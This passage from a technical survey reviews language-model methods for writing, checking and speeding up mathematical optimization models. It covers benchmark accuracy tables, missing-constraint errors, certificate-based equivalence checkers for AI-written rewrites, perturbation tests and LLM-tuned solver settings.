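*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) credits OptiMUS with establishing the standard design in 2024. OptiMUS divides the work among several GPT-4 agents. One formulates the model, another writes the code and a third evaluates the result. Any error message goes back to the agents for another attempt. On one benchmark of linear and mixed-integer problems, OptiMUS beat ordinary prompting by more than 40 percentage points.

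Later systems added more specialized agents, but much of the benefit seems to come from running the code and revising it. Luo and colleagues had a single language model do this in a simple loop. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the loop raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 46.5% to 65.2%. OptiMUS reached 60.7% with the same language model, and the loop also beat the five other pipelines in the comparison.

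Fine-tuning instead changes the language model itself by training it further on examples of the task. This requires many written problem descriptions paired with correct optimization models. The OptMATH project generates both the mathematical models and their matching descriptions. SIRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes a program, a solver runs it, and the training procedure rewards the program according to its syntax, feasibility and solution quality. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Skill Retrieval and Arbitration for Optimization Modeling*, consider solver feedback a stronger training signal than ordinary examples. They also point out that correcting a recurring mistake in a fine-tuned model may take another round of training.

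SemOPT trains a second model to judge whether a program matches its description. The training data pair correct programs with wrong ones that still run. Zhou and colleagues made some of the wrong programs by damaging correct ones, for example by deleting a constraint or letting an on/off variable take fractional values. If a new program scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system searches for alternatives, reconsidering first the overall strategy, then the equations, then the code.

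To test whether the score depends on the description, Zhou and colleagues started with a problem that required whole units of food and a program that enforced this requirement. When they changed the description to allow fractions but kept the program the same, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.41. The score therefore depends on individual requirements, but it is a learned estimate and does not prove anything about the program.

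### Accuracy on EfficientOpt

The 561 modelling tasks from *Right Answers, Costly Models* form a benchmark called EfficientOpt. Its developers redesigned existing problems so that a known modelling technique would help with each one, and at least two experts reviewed every task. As before, a program counts as correct if the value it reports as optimal matches the reference answer. The last three rows of the table show fine-tuned models.

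| Language model | Correct | "Optimal" but wrong | No "optimal" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 512 | 10 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 447 | 23 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 442 | 36 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 441 | 25 | 95 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 433 | 23 | 105 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 394 | 27 | 140 |
| GLM-5.1 | 390 | 40 | 131 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 369 | 28 | 164 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 315 | 33 | 213 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 313 | 56 | 192 |
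| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 208 | 37 | 316 |
| OptMATH (32B) | 137 | 52 | 372 |
| SIRL (32B) | 118 | 70 | 373 |
| LLMOPT (14B) | 36 | 41 | 484 |

For a user without a reference answer, the most important figure is the share of "optimal" results that are wrong. It was 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15% for Qwen 3 32B and 7.3% for the 11 general-purpose models together.

The risk also depends on the type of problem. The general-purpose models solved 93.9% of tasks that split into independent parts, but only 27.3% of those designed for column generation, the method that airline planners use to add possible tours as needed. The second figure is rough because there were only five column-generation tasks. Of the 55 attempts at them, 41 ended with an "optimal" status, and 26 of those were wrong.

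The best fine-tuned model, OptMATH, solved only 24.4% of the tasks, although some came from its own project's benchmark. According to Peran and colleagues, SIRL had outperformed OpenAI's o3 on most benchmarks in 2025, but it solved only 21.0% of these tasks. The scores were low partly because of the test conditions. Each fine-tuned model's programs ran on one processor thread with 2 GiB of memory, and 108 of OptMATH's programs reached a time or memory limit. Even if all 108 had been correct, OptMATH would have solved 44% of the tasks, and ten of the 11 general-purpose models solved more than that.

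More likely, fine-tuning made these models dependent on a particular format. Smaller versions of OptMATH and SIRL solved only one task between them, mostly because their programs did not compile or lacked a required function. Peran and colleagues report a similar problem in another test, where OptMATH's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 30% when it was prompted to reason step by step.

### Correct models that solve slowly

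Two models can have the same best plan, but one can take much longer to solve. In the three-generator example, a language model could replace *a* ≤ 100*x* with *a* ≤ 100 and *a* ≤ 1000*x*, and do the same for B and C. The best plan would still cost £6,000. But in the linear relaxation, A could run at full capacity with its switch *x* at only 0.1, so the solver's first bound would fall from £5,750 to £4,625. The solver would then have to close a gap of £1,375 instead of £250, which could require checking many more cases in a large problem.

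*Right Answers, Costly Models* measured the effect by comparing each correct program with two reference versions, one ordinary and one by an expert. The language models' programs typically took about half to two-thirds as long to solve as the ordinary version, but 1.5 to 2 times as long as the expert version. For every language model, most correct programs were slower than the expert's. The slowest tenth took about 70% of the total time. In one extreme case, a program by Qwen 3.6 27B ran for almost two hours on a task that the expert version solved in 15 seconds.

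A slow formulation may not matter for a problem that is solved only once, because writing the program took longer than building and solving the model in more than half of the correct runs. But a grid operator solves the same model every day, so the delay would recur until someone improved the formulation.

### Older benchmarks and their answer keys

EfficientOpt's scores are easier to interpret than those on IndustryOR, an older benchmark. *OptSkills* (2026) describes IndustryOR as 100 practical problems from several industries, again scored by whether the optimal value matches an answer key. Published scores vary widely:

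| System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OptiMUS-0.3 with GPT-4o | 37% | *ORPilot* |
| ORPilot with GPT-4o | 46% | *ORPilot* |
| LLMOPT | 57% | Peran and colleagues |
| SemOPT with GPT-4.1 Nano | 64% | Zhou and colleagues |
| ORPilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | *ORPilot* |
| OR-LLM-Agent | 78% | *TriVAL* |
| OR-LLM-Agent with extra validation | 83% | *TriVAL* |

Replacing GPT-4o with a newer language model raised ORPilot's score by 29 points, while ORPilot's and OptiMUS's scores differed by nine points. Comparisons between sources are less reliable because the sources may use different versions of the benchmark. SemOPT's score of 64.3% corresponds to 27 of 42 problems, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues used a smaller version.

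The answer keys are a more serious problem. Peran and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 15% to 54% of the answers in such benchmarks, with IndustryOR the worst. If 54% of the answers were wrong, a perfect modeller would score about 46%. A higher score would mean that the researchers used a corrected key or that the system reproduced some of the key's mistakes. Peran and colleagues treat the published scores as optimistic upper bounds, but errors in the key can also cause correct models to be counted as failures, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower.

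RetailOpt-190 avoids this problem because its developers verified the solutions by hand. It contains 190 retail problems in which several constraints affect the answer at once. Peran and colleagues report a best score of 31.1%, from a version of Claude Opus with an added checking method. Without that method, it scored 22.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver a feasible problem 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% of its optimization models were correct. Both language models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of current accuracy. But they show that when many requirements interact, silent errors can be far more common than the 7.3% on EfficientOpt.

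### Missing and wrong constraints

Zhou and colleagues classified the 40 errors that SemOPT still made on three difficult benchmarks. Nine came from the overall strategy, such as the choice of problem type, and only three from the code. The other 28 were in the mathematical model: 15 in the constraints, seven in the variables, four in the objective and two in the parameters. Constraints cause the most errors because problem descriptions often imply a requirement without stating it. In one IndustryOR problem, a firm could fill unmet demand in a later period. The first model used the standard rule that stock cannot be negative, which ruled this out.

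Code errors are rare in this breakdown partly because SemOPT had already repaired most of them. During its search, 33% to 47% of candidates had at least one execution error before repair. On EfficientOpt, 82% of the general-purpose models' failures were visible, meaning the program crashed, ran out of time or otherwise ended without an "optimal" result. SemOPT's sample is also small and comes from a weak language model, so a stronger model might produce a different mix of errors.

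A missing constraint usually makes a plan look better than it is. Suppose a language model omits *a* ≤ 100*x* from the three-generator example. Nothing now limits A's output or requires its switch to be on. The solver will therefore run A at 150 MW while listing it as off, for £3,000, half the true minimum. The certificate takes one line:

> cost ≥ 20*a* + 50*b* + 70*c* ≥ 20(*a* + *b* + *c*) = 20 × 150 = 3,000

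Even a formally verified checker would accept this proof. An operator would notice a unit producing power while off, but might miss a similar error in a model with hundreds of thousands of constraints.

Some omissions do not change the answer at a given demand. If the language model leaves out B's capacity but still ties B's output to its switch, the best plan at a demand of 150 MW is unchanged at £6,000, and a benchmark that compares objective values will mark the optimization model correct. At 210 MW, the resulting plan would run B at 110 MW, which is 10 MW above its limit, and the calculated cost would be £9,000 instead of the true £9,300.

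Zhou and colleagues measured how much this affects scores by comparing whole models on 100 linear programs. SemOPT matched the reference objective value on 49, and a human audit found that 47 of its models were correct. In one of the false matches, the problem required an investment of exactly 200,000 yuan, but the model allowed any amount up to that. The objective values still matched because the best plan spent the full amount. The two-point difference is small, but each problem came with only one set of data. When a company reuses a model every day with new data, such errors have many more chances to affect the result.

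### Tests on realistic projects

Most of these benchmarks give the language model a complete description of the problem. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead gave AI agents 107 tasks with business rules and data spread over several files. A hidden program checked whether each plan satisfied the hard constraints and was good enough compared with a reference solution. The best agent passed 35.5% of the tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. Missed operational rules were among the main causes of failure, and many feasible plans failed because they fell too far short of the reference.

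The agents in that test used language models from early 2026 or earlier. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 31 problems from paid consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total. The agents received the client's original files with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client who knew the business but not operations research. The researchers then compared the agents' plans with those the real clients had accepted from human experts.

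Grok 4.6 satisfied all the hard constraints most often, in 88% of runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 85%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 77%, and the weakest of the 11 language models in 45%. Feasible plans were close to the expert's in quality, with averages ranging from 97% to 101% of the expert standard. Each average covers only the problems for which the language model found a feasible plan, so it does not show that agents optimize as well as experts in general. Infeasible plans account for most of the difference between the language models and the experts, and they caused about 86% of Grok 4.6's shortfall.

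*OR-License* and *ORAgentBench* use different tasks and scoring rules, so the higher success rates in *OR-License* do not measure progress since *ORAgentBench*. The higher rates do weaken the objection that language models can handle only textbook exercises. However, both tests relied on a hidden checker that already contained the client's rules. A new client would have no such checker, and at a success rate of 88% it would receive a plan that broke a hard constraint about one time in eight.

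### The case for cheaper modelling

The argument that AI contributes most by making modelling cheaper starts from the cost of expertise. Liu and colleagues describe modelling as labour-intensive expert work, and Li and colleagues note that a real project may need specialists in the business, its data, optimization and software. The projects in *OR-License* were worth an average of about $119,000 per problem. Many smaller firms could not justify that expense, so they plan by habit or with a spreadsheet.

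Such a firm has more to gain from its first optimization model than an experienced user has from a better solver. If the operator of the three generators always ran A and C together, a basic model would save £600 an hour by replacing C with B. An operator who already had a plan within 0.1% of the optimum could save at most about £6 an hour by switching to the optimal plan.

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes modelling difficult. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) argue in *TACIT* that even a perfect translation of the written description would omit requirements that experts never wrote down. In their example, a manufacturer makes motors and machines, and every machine needs a motor. If nobody states this rule, the optimal plan is to build three machines and no motors. A planner would correct the plan to two of each, but that correction alone does not reveal the missing rule, because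 several other constraints, or a different objective, would produce the same plan.

*TACIT* combines a language model's general knowledge with optimization to infer the rule behind a series of planners' corrections. It recovered the intended model in 30 of 38 test cases, compared with 23 for the best alternative. The method only works if planners notice bad plans and correct them, so a firm would have to use the faulty model under supervision for a while.

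Evidence from industry does not settle the argument, because the reported savings were not in modelling time. Microsoft's 23% saving was in the time planners spent investigating hardware allocations, and the 120-fold speed-up that Peran and colleagues cite for Nvidia's cuOpt was in calculating routes. To measure the saving in modelling time, a company would have to compare similar projects with and without AI, counting the time experts spent checking and correcting the results.

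Whether AI saves time could depend on how long its models take to check. Suppose an expert takes ten days to write a model or three days to check one written by an AI, and has to write the model from scratch if the AI's is wrong. At Grok 4.6's failure rate in *OR-License*, the expected time with AI is about 3 + 0.12 × 10 = 4.2 days. At the failure rate of the best agent in *ORAgentBench*, it is about 9.4 days, which is hardly an improvement on ten. If checking took nine days, the AI would save no time even at the lower failure rate.

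## Checking a model that an AI wrote or rewrote

How long an expert needs to check an AI's model depends on what the expert can compare it with. If the AI rewrote a model that the planner already trusts, software can prove that the new version has the same optimum. If the AI wrote the model from a description, the model has to match what people meant by that description, which no proof can fully establish.

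### Proving that a rewrite is safe

Planners have good reason to let an AI rewrite a trusted model, since a better formulation can be far faster to solve. But a rewrite that is missing a constraint may also be faster to solve, because the problem is easier.

*RPX* (November 2026) presents a checker for rewrites of mixed-integer linear programs. It takes the two models and a certificate, and checks the rewrite without solving either model. The certificate must contain a rule that converts every feasible plan in the original model into a feasible plan in the rewritten one with an objective value that is no worse, and a second rule that does the same in the opposite direction.

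In the paper's example, a planner chooses how many units, *q*, to send along a route made of two links in series: 0, 1 or 2. The planner pays 1 to open the first link and 2 to open the second. Neither link can carry more than two units, and every unit that arrives brings in 2. With *u* and *v* as the on/off variables for the links, an agent merges them into a single variable, *w*:

> original: minimize *u* + 2*v* − 2*q*, subject to *q* ≤ 2*u* and *q* ≤ 2*v*
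>
> rewritten: minimize 3*w* − 2*q*, subject to *q* ≤ 2*w*

The original has six feasible plans and the rewrite has four. A checker that required identical feasible sets, or a one-to-one match between plans, would reject the rewrite. Yet the missing plans are the two that open one link and send nothing, which no planner would want. The no-worse rules allow for this:

- **Original to rewritten.** If *q* is 0, set *w* to 0. The new cost is zero, which is no more than before. If *q* is 1 or 2, the constraints force both links open, so set *w* to 1. The cost is unchanged.
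- **Rewritten to original.** Set *u* and *v* equal to *w*. The plan is feasible and costs the same.

The best original plan therefore has a counterpart in the rewrite that costs no more, so the rewrite's optimum cannot be higher than the original's. The second rule implies that it cannot be lower and gives a way to turn the rewrite's best plan into instructions for the two real links.

The checker itself determines what the certificate has to prove, by substituting the conversion rule into the target model and listing every limit, whole-number requirement, constraint and cost comparison that must hold. An agent therefore cannot get a bad rewrite accepted by leaving out a condition. The certificate then proves each item using exact arithmetic, rounding and division into cases. Six built-in rules cover common patterns that would otherwise need very long proofs. For six independent choices among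 several options, one of these rules shortened the certificate from 9.99 MB to about 3 kB.

The researchers tested the checker on an AI agent's rewrites of all 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark collection, and it certified every one. The median check took 0.312 seconds and the longest 57.8 seconds, on models with up to 1.4 million variables. The checker also rejected all 12,544 certificates that the researchers had confirmed to be invalid, and all 240 attempts to use a certificate with the wrong pair of models. The researchers had prepared the rewrites and certificates beforehand, so the perfect score doesn't measure how often agents succeed. The timings don't include writing the certificates.

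A planner who relies on the result must trust the code that reads the two models, does the exact arithmetic, applies the rules and generates the list of conditions. The planner does not have to trust the agent or the author of the certificate. The checker's own part of the trusted code is only 3,893 lines, but it has no formal proof of correctness, unlike the checkers for the solver certificates described earlier.

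### Other ways to compare two models

The simplest test is to solve the original and rewritten models and compare their optimal values. EquivaMap, a 2025 method, uses a language model to propose a translation between the two sets of variables. Software then translates the rewritten model's optimal solution and checks that it is feasible and optimal in the original. Both tests cover only one solution for one set of data.

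*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) instead uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), in which a solver for logical formulas searches all plans for a counterexample. It looks first for a plan that is feasible in only one of the models, then for two plans that the models rank differently by cost. If it proves that neither exists, the models have the same best plans. A language model still has to match the variables between the two models. The method classified 149 of 150 pairs of nonlinear models correctly, and its one error came from an incomplete match.

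*FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) has an AI agent translate a model and its rewrite into the proof assistant Lean and try to prove them equivalent for every possible set of data. On 54 pairs, the method accepted all 42 valid rewrites and none of the 12 invalid ones. Comparing optimal values gave the right verdict on 83.3% of the pairs, and EquivaMap did so on 81.5%. A FLARE run took about seven minutes and cost $1.18 on average.

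Robbins and colleagues also found five invalid cutting planes and four invalid reformulations in earlier AI-generated work. One cutting plane, for planning a tour of several cities, banned any triangle through the first city. This rules out every tour of three cities, because such a tour is itself a triangle, but it is harmless with four or more cities, so tests on larger examples would never reveal the error.

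Claude Opus 5 also judged all 54 pairs correctly without writing a proof, in 14 seconds and for about five cents each, so the proofs did not improve accuracy on this benchmark. With a proof, however, a planner checking a new pair does not have to trust the language model's judgement, provided that the Lean versions match the original models. A doctoral student in operations research read all 109 Lean versions in the benchmark line by line and found no errors.

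The methods also use different definitions of a valid rewrite. The table applies their definitions to the two-link rewrite and to two changes in the three-generator example: giving all costs in pence, and dropping the limit on B's capacity when demand is 150 MW.

| Method | Two-link rewrite | Costs in pence | No limit on B at 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing optimal values | Accept | Reject | Accept |
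| EquivaMap | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Bhattacharyya and Baranwal | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Robbins and colleagues | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| *RPX* | Accept | Reject | Accept |

The two methods that reject the two-link rewrite require it to preserve the cost ranking of all plans. It can't, because the original's plans have five different costs and the rewrite's have only four. The method in *RPX* ignores the ranking of inferior plans but compares costs in their original units, so it rejects a rewrite that converts costs to pence.

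The last column shows a limitation of the no-worse criterion: a faulty model can meet it on one day's data and fail it on another's. As the previous section showed, dropping B's limit does not change the best plan at 150 MW, so a certificate could convert every plan in either model into that one and be right about that day's answer. At 210 MW, no certificate could exist, because the faulty model has a plan cheaper than any in the original. An operator who reuses a rewrite therefore needs either a new certificate for each day's data or a proof that covers all data.

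### When the documents agree and are still wrong

Equivalence checks can also test whether a language model's code matches the mathematics it often writes out first. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used SMT to compare the two in 18,204 outputs from six models in the older Qwen2.5 family. Where the check was conclusive, about one in five pairs described different problems. After automatic repair, the mathematics and code matched in 88.2% of all outputs, but only 40.2% had the right answer. The two can match even when both leave out the same requirement.

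In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) discusses the same problem in AI-written software. He calls for automatically translating what users want into specifications that software can check, from simple tests to full formal descriptions, and points out that only the user can decide whether a specification is right. Zhang and colleagues can prove that a model enforces a formal requirement and link that requirement to the sentence it came from. They cannot prove that the formula expresses what the writer of the sentence meant, although a planner can still look for evidence that it doesn't.

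### Perturbation tests for missing constraints

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing constraints by changing numbers that should affect the result. A language model lists the limits and costs in the problem description. The software then cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value, or multiplies a demand by 100, and solves the model again. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, the constraint is probably missing, and the language model tries to repair the code. If the value changes by more than 30%, or the problem becomes infeasible, the constraint passes the test.

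In the three-generator example, cutting A's capacity to 0.1 MW raises the cost from £6,000 to £9,100, so A's limit passes. If the language model had left out *a* ≤ 100*x*, the cost would have stayed at £3,000 and the test would have exposed the omission. But cutting C's capacity changes nothing, because the best plan does not use C, so the test would wrongly report C's limit as missing.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove that no threshold can avoid such false alarms and still be useful. They replace the threshold with rules that every correct model must obey. For instance, raising a capacity can never make the best plan worse, and swapping all the data of two interchangeable units must leave the cost unchanged. These rules flagged none of 326 correct models, whereas the researchers' own version of the *ReLoop* test flagged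 54.9%. They also compared several methods on 132 models with deliberate changes and 60 correct ones:

| Method | Changed models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from Li and Hai | 47.7% | 0% |
| Threshold test from Lian and colleagues | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Review by Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| Majority of five reviews by DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The rules miss more than half of the changes, although 24 of the 132 were harmless or had no effect in any of the tests. They are worst at detecting missing constraints. In a larger experiment, the rules caught 42.9% of deleted constraints when they had a trusted description of the model's structure. Without one, they caught none, because a deleted constraint leaves nothing in the model to test. The threshold test caught 86.8% of deleted constraints. Missing and wrong constraints are among the most common errors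 in AI-written models, so a planner might reasonably choose the threshold test, even though it is noisier, and investigate each alarm.

Errors of scale are also hard to find. If a model used £5 instead of £50 for B's running cost, raising that cost would still make plans more expensive, as it should. The swap test is almost the only rule that could detect such errors, and it works only if the problem has two interchangeable units.

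Finding an error helps only if the language model can correct it. On one benchmark, Lian and colleagues used perturbation tests to raise Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%. The process corrected 11 optimization models but made two correct ones incorrect. On RetailOpt-190, which they created, the tests did not improve exact accuracy. The improvement mentioned in the previous section came instead from a prompt that made the language model work in stages.

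Detection rates also depend on the kind of error. When Zhang and colleagues tested *ReLoop* on their mismatches between mathematics and code, it flagged only 9.5%. *Opt-Verifier*, which uses language models to review a model's structure and solutions, flagged 86.9% of the mismatches but also 58.2% of the pairs that matched.

### Sentences and plans that people can judge

An operator who cannot read constraints can check a plain-language description of them. For the three generators, the description might include "each unit can run at any level from zero to its capacity". An operator who knew that B could not run below 60 MW would object. *SAC-Opt* automates the comparison by reconstructing the meaning of each part of the model from the code and correcting the parts that differ from the original description. This improved accuracy by an average of 7.7% on seven datasets. Without the operator,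 the comparison would miss the 60 MW minimum if the original description omitted it.

Translating back to check for errors can be more rigorous in chip design. In *SpecLoop* (2026), a language model describes an existing circuit in words, the system rebuilds a circuit from that description, and a formal checker compares the two circuits. In one case this exposed a description with the wrong type of reset. The method works because the original circuit is already a formal object, but a planner who starts with a description has no formal original to compare against.

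Test cases let people check the model without reading it. Zero demand should cost nothing, a demand of 270 MW should be infeasible, and last Tuesday's data should produce a plan that the operators recognize. *VeriSimpl* uses the solver to generate simplified cases for this kind of diagnosis.

Independent formulations can help a planner choose informative cases. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* argues that relying on a single AI-written model is risky and proposes generating several. If one of them omits B's capacity limit, comparing it with a correct model at 210 MW will reveal the disagreement. The operator can then resolve it by saying whether B can produce 110 MW.

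Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that does this for ordinary code. It finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree, then asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The tasks were short programming exercises, so the gain could be smaller for a scheduling model with hundreds of interacting rules.

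Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that one of them is wrong. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write eight models for each problem and took the most common answer. On one benchmark, accuracy rose only from 35.1% to 39.3%, although at least one of the eight was right on 50.6% of the problems. If the problem description does not mention B's minimum output, all eight will probably omit it.

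Experts auditing a model can draw on knowledge outside the description, but they also overlook errors. In one of Lahiri's examples, reviewers had judged that a specification for finding the common elements of two lists was strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, which an empty result always satisfies. An automated test found the flaw. A scheduling model with every capacity limit but no demand constraint would have the same flaw, because switching everything off would satisfy it.

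Automated tests also need auditing. Li and Hai examined 155 AI-written models that their rules had flagged even though the optimal value was correct. Only 23.2% had real defects. Most of the other alarms arose because a language model had mislabelled the role of a number, for example by marking a rate per unit as a capacity. The rules are mathematically certain only if the numbers are labelled correctly.

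### Have modellers always done this?

An experienced modeller could reply that most of this is ordinary validation. Li and Hai begin with an operations researcher questioning a junior colleague's model, asking whether a larger budget would improve the plan and whether the company would really spend nothing if demand were zero. Their software runs the same checks, using theory that is about 50 years old. Daily operation is an even stricter test, because it can reveal facts that no description contains. If unit B shuts down whenever the schedule sets it to 50 MW, the operator will soon learn about the 60 MW minimum.

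The modeller is largely right about intent. AI makes it easier to write tests, describe a model in plain language and find cases where two versions give different results. The final judgement still depends on the people who run the system and on what happens when they use the plan. A firm with no modeller gains more from AI, because it may have had no validation before.

The reply is weaker for rewritten models. Running a plan can reveal that it fails, but not that the model wrongly ruled out a cheaper one. Suppose an agent speeds up the three-generator model by adding *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2, the cutting plane from the section on solvers, which is valid when demand is 150 MW. If the operator keeps it when demand falls to 90 MW, the solver will switch on C unnecessarily, and the plan will cost £2,900 instead of £2,800. The town will still have all the power it needs, and no meter will show the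 wasted £100. The rewritten model would fail the no-worse check that day, because its cheapest plan costs more than the original's.

Optimization researchers could already certify some transformations, such as presolve for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. The newer checker also accepts continuous variables and does not need a record of the steps that led to the rewrite. An operator could let an untrusted agent try thousands of rewrites and use only those with valid certificates. The checking uses exact arithmetic and no AI. AI contributes the rewrites and, in the Lean method, the proofs, which few modellers would have time to write for every change. This is a real addition to optimization practice, but it depends on the original model being sound. If the original lacks B's 60 MW minimum, a certified rewrite can produce the same impossible plan faster.

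## AI in the search for solutions: speed and scale

A sound model can still take too long to solve. MISO has three hours to clear its market, and some planners have problems that no solver has ever finished. Some AI methods can speed up the search while keeping the solver's proof intact. Others give up the proof for speed or can make it wrong.

### Advice that leaves the proof intact

Branch and bound leaves many choices open, such as which variable to split on next. In the three-generator example, splitting on B's switch proves the £6,000 optimum in two cases. Suppose a language model advised splitting on A's switch instead. With A off, B and C would have to meet demand, at a cost of at least £9,083.33. With A on, the bound would stay at £5,750, because A was already fully on in the relaxed solution. The solver would still have to split on B's switch, so the proof would take three cases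 instead of two, but it would still be valid.

A suggested starting plan is also harmless, because the solver discards it if it fails the feasibility check. A good suggestion lets the solver rule out cases sooner.

Most settings affect only speed, but a few change what "optimal" means. If an AI tuner raised the permitted gap to 15%, the solver could stop with the £6,600 plan and a bound of £5,750, and still report "optimal". Whoever sets up the tuner should therefore prevent it from changing the gap limit and the tolerances.

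Cutting planes need more care. An AI can safely choose among the types of cuts that the solver derives from the model, but a constraint written by the AI could rule out the best plan. Such a constraint needs its own proof, as do the rewritten models in the previous section.

### Plans without bounds

An AI can also produce the plan itself. As with UPS's delivery routes, it is easy to check that the plan is feasible, but there is no bound on how far it is from optimal.

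Large neighbourhood search improves a plan by keeping most of it fixed and re-optimising the rest with a solver. Starting from the £6,600 plan, it might keep A at 100 MW and re-optimise B and C, which leads to the £6,000 plan. The solver's proof then covers only plans with A at 100 MW. *Large Language Model-driven Large Neighborhood Search for Large-Scale MILP Problems* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to evolve the rule for choosing which part to re-optimise. After training on a few small problems, the method beat Gurobi and SCIP on large ones.

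The operator can get a bound separately by solving the linear relaxation. For a very large model or thousands of demand forecasts, even the relaxation may take too long to solve. A neural network could predict its dual prices instead.

### A bound from a predicted price

Suppose a network predicts a demand price of £60 and a rent of £25 on A's capacity. Used directly, these numbers give 60 × 150 − 25 × 100 = £6,500. This cannot be a lower bound, because there is a plan that costs £6,000. The prediction is infeasible for the dual problem, since the rents are too low for the price.

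The remedy is to keep the predicted price and calculate the rents from it. With switching costs spread over capacity, a megawatt-hour costs £30 from A, £55 from B and £71⅔ from C. At a price of £60, A's rent must be at least £30 and B's at least £5, and C needs none. The corrected bound is 60 × 150 − 30 × 100 − 5 × 100 = £5,500. For any price *p*, the same steps give:

> cost ≥ 150*p* − 100 × max(*p* − 30, 0) − 100 × max(*p* − 55, 0) − 60 × max(*p* − 71⅔, 0)

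| Predicted price | Proved lower bound on cost |
|---|---|
| £40 | £5,000 |
| £50 | £5,500 |
| £55 | £5,750 |
| £60 | £5,500 |
| £80 | £4,000 |

Every bound in the table is valid, as is the bound from a price picked at random. Training only makes the bound tighter. No single price can give a bound above £5,750, the optimum of the relaxation. To reach £6,000, the network would have to predict one price for the case with B off and another for the case with B on.

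The correction is easy here because each rent depends on only one unit. If B had to stay on for four hours after starting, calculating its contribution to the bound would require solving a small scheduling problem. In a model with many shared constraints, correcting the prediction could take almost as long as solving the relaxation.

### Branching rules written by a language model

For many problems, the choice of branching variable greatly affects solving time. Researchers have often trained neural networks to imitate strong branching, an expert rule that makes good choices but is slow to compute. *LLM4Branch* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the rule as a short program. The program scores each candidate variable on a few of its features, and the solver branches on the highest-scoring one. An optimizer tunes the numbers in the program, the solver tests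 the program on sample problems, and the language model uses the results to write the next version.

This loop ran 200 times for each type of problem, using only eight training problems. Hou and colleagues then compared the final programs with the default rule of SCIP 8 on 80 new problems of each type and size. On medium-sized problems, the new rules took 30% to 57% less time. The results were less consistent on the hardest set, which had a limit of one hour per problem. Average times include the unsolved problems:

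| Problem type | Default rule: seconds (solved) | LLM4Branch: seconds (solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 983 (60) | 953 (61) |
| Combinatorial auctions | 222 (80) | 245 (79) |
| Facility location | 675 (80) | 512 (80) |
| Independent set | 2,344 (27) | 1,512 (39) |

The program for independent-set problems made the same choice as strong branching in 25% of decisions, a lower share than any of the imitators, but it was the fastest method on those problems. A variant trained to imitate strong branching took about four times as long on the easy set. Imitating an expert rule can therefore be the wrong goal if the user wants speed.

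A faster search can produce a longer proof. On the hard facility-location problems, the default rule needed an average of 182 cases and the new rule needed 406. The new rule was still faster because it spent less time on each case. An operator who needs a certificate might prefer the slower rule, since the certificate has to justify every case.

### Choosing a solver's settings

The solver Gurobi has over 200 adjustable settings, and the best choice depends on the problem. When Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GRIMIP*, simply asked language models to recommend settings, the results ranged from 1.1% better than the default to 3.6% worse. Their full method runs Gurobi for 30 seconds, has the language model pick the six settings most likely to matter, and tests a series of combinations. After each test, the model uses the results to suggest the next candidates.

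*GRIMIP* measures the gap over the whole run, so a lower score means the solver closed the gap sooner. It improved the score by 12.7% on problems from MIPLIB and by 25% to 46% on four narrower collections. But much of the improvement came from trying several combinations of settings. Random settings with the same number of trials improved the MIPLIB score by 9.9%. The language model contributed more on a set of shipping problems, where *GRIMIP* improved the score by 42.3% and random settings improved it by 25.8%.

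Tuning also takes a lot of computation. On one collection of problems, the method tested about 11 combinations of settings per problem, and the researchers scored the settings on the same problems they had used for tuning. A grid operator would benefit only if settings tuned on Monday's problem also worked on Tuesday's, which this comparison did not test.

*Nominate-then-Adjudicate* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the trial runs. A conventional machine-learning model shortlists ten combinations of SCIP settings, and a language model picks one after reading a summary of the problem and notes on past results. On 400 generated problems, this reduced total solving time by 69.6% compared with the default settings.

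Most of the saving does not require the language model. In a separate test on 1,600 problems, the conventional model's first choice cut solving time by 43.8%, and adding the language model raised this to 50.4%. These problems took only 0.5 to 5 seconds to solve with default settings, and the figures exclude the time the language model takes to answer. More than a few seconds for that answer would cancel the saving. The method may be more useful for long runs, but Zhao and colleagues have yet to confirm this.

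### New solver code and open problems

AI agents can also extend the solver. In *Agentic MIP Research*, Xu, Zhou and Pokutta (2026) had agents search MIPLIB for patterns that SCIP does not exploit and write plugins that exploit them. Each plugin tightens the limits on variables. In the three-generator example, if B is off, C can supply at most 60 MW, so A must supply at least 90 MW. SCIP would find this limit from a single constraint, but the plugins combine information from several constraints.

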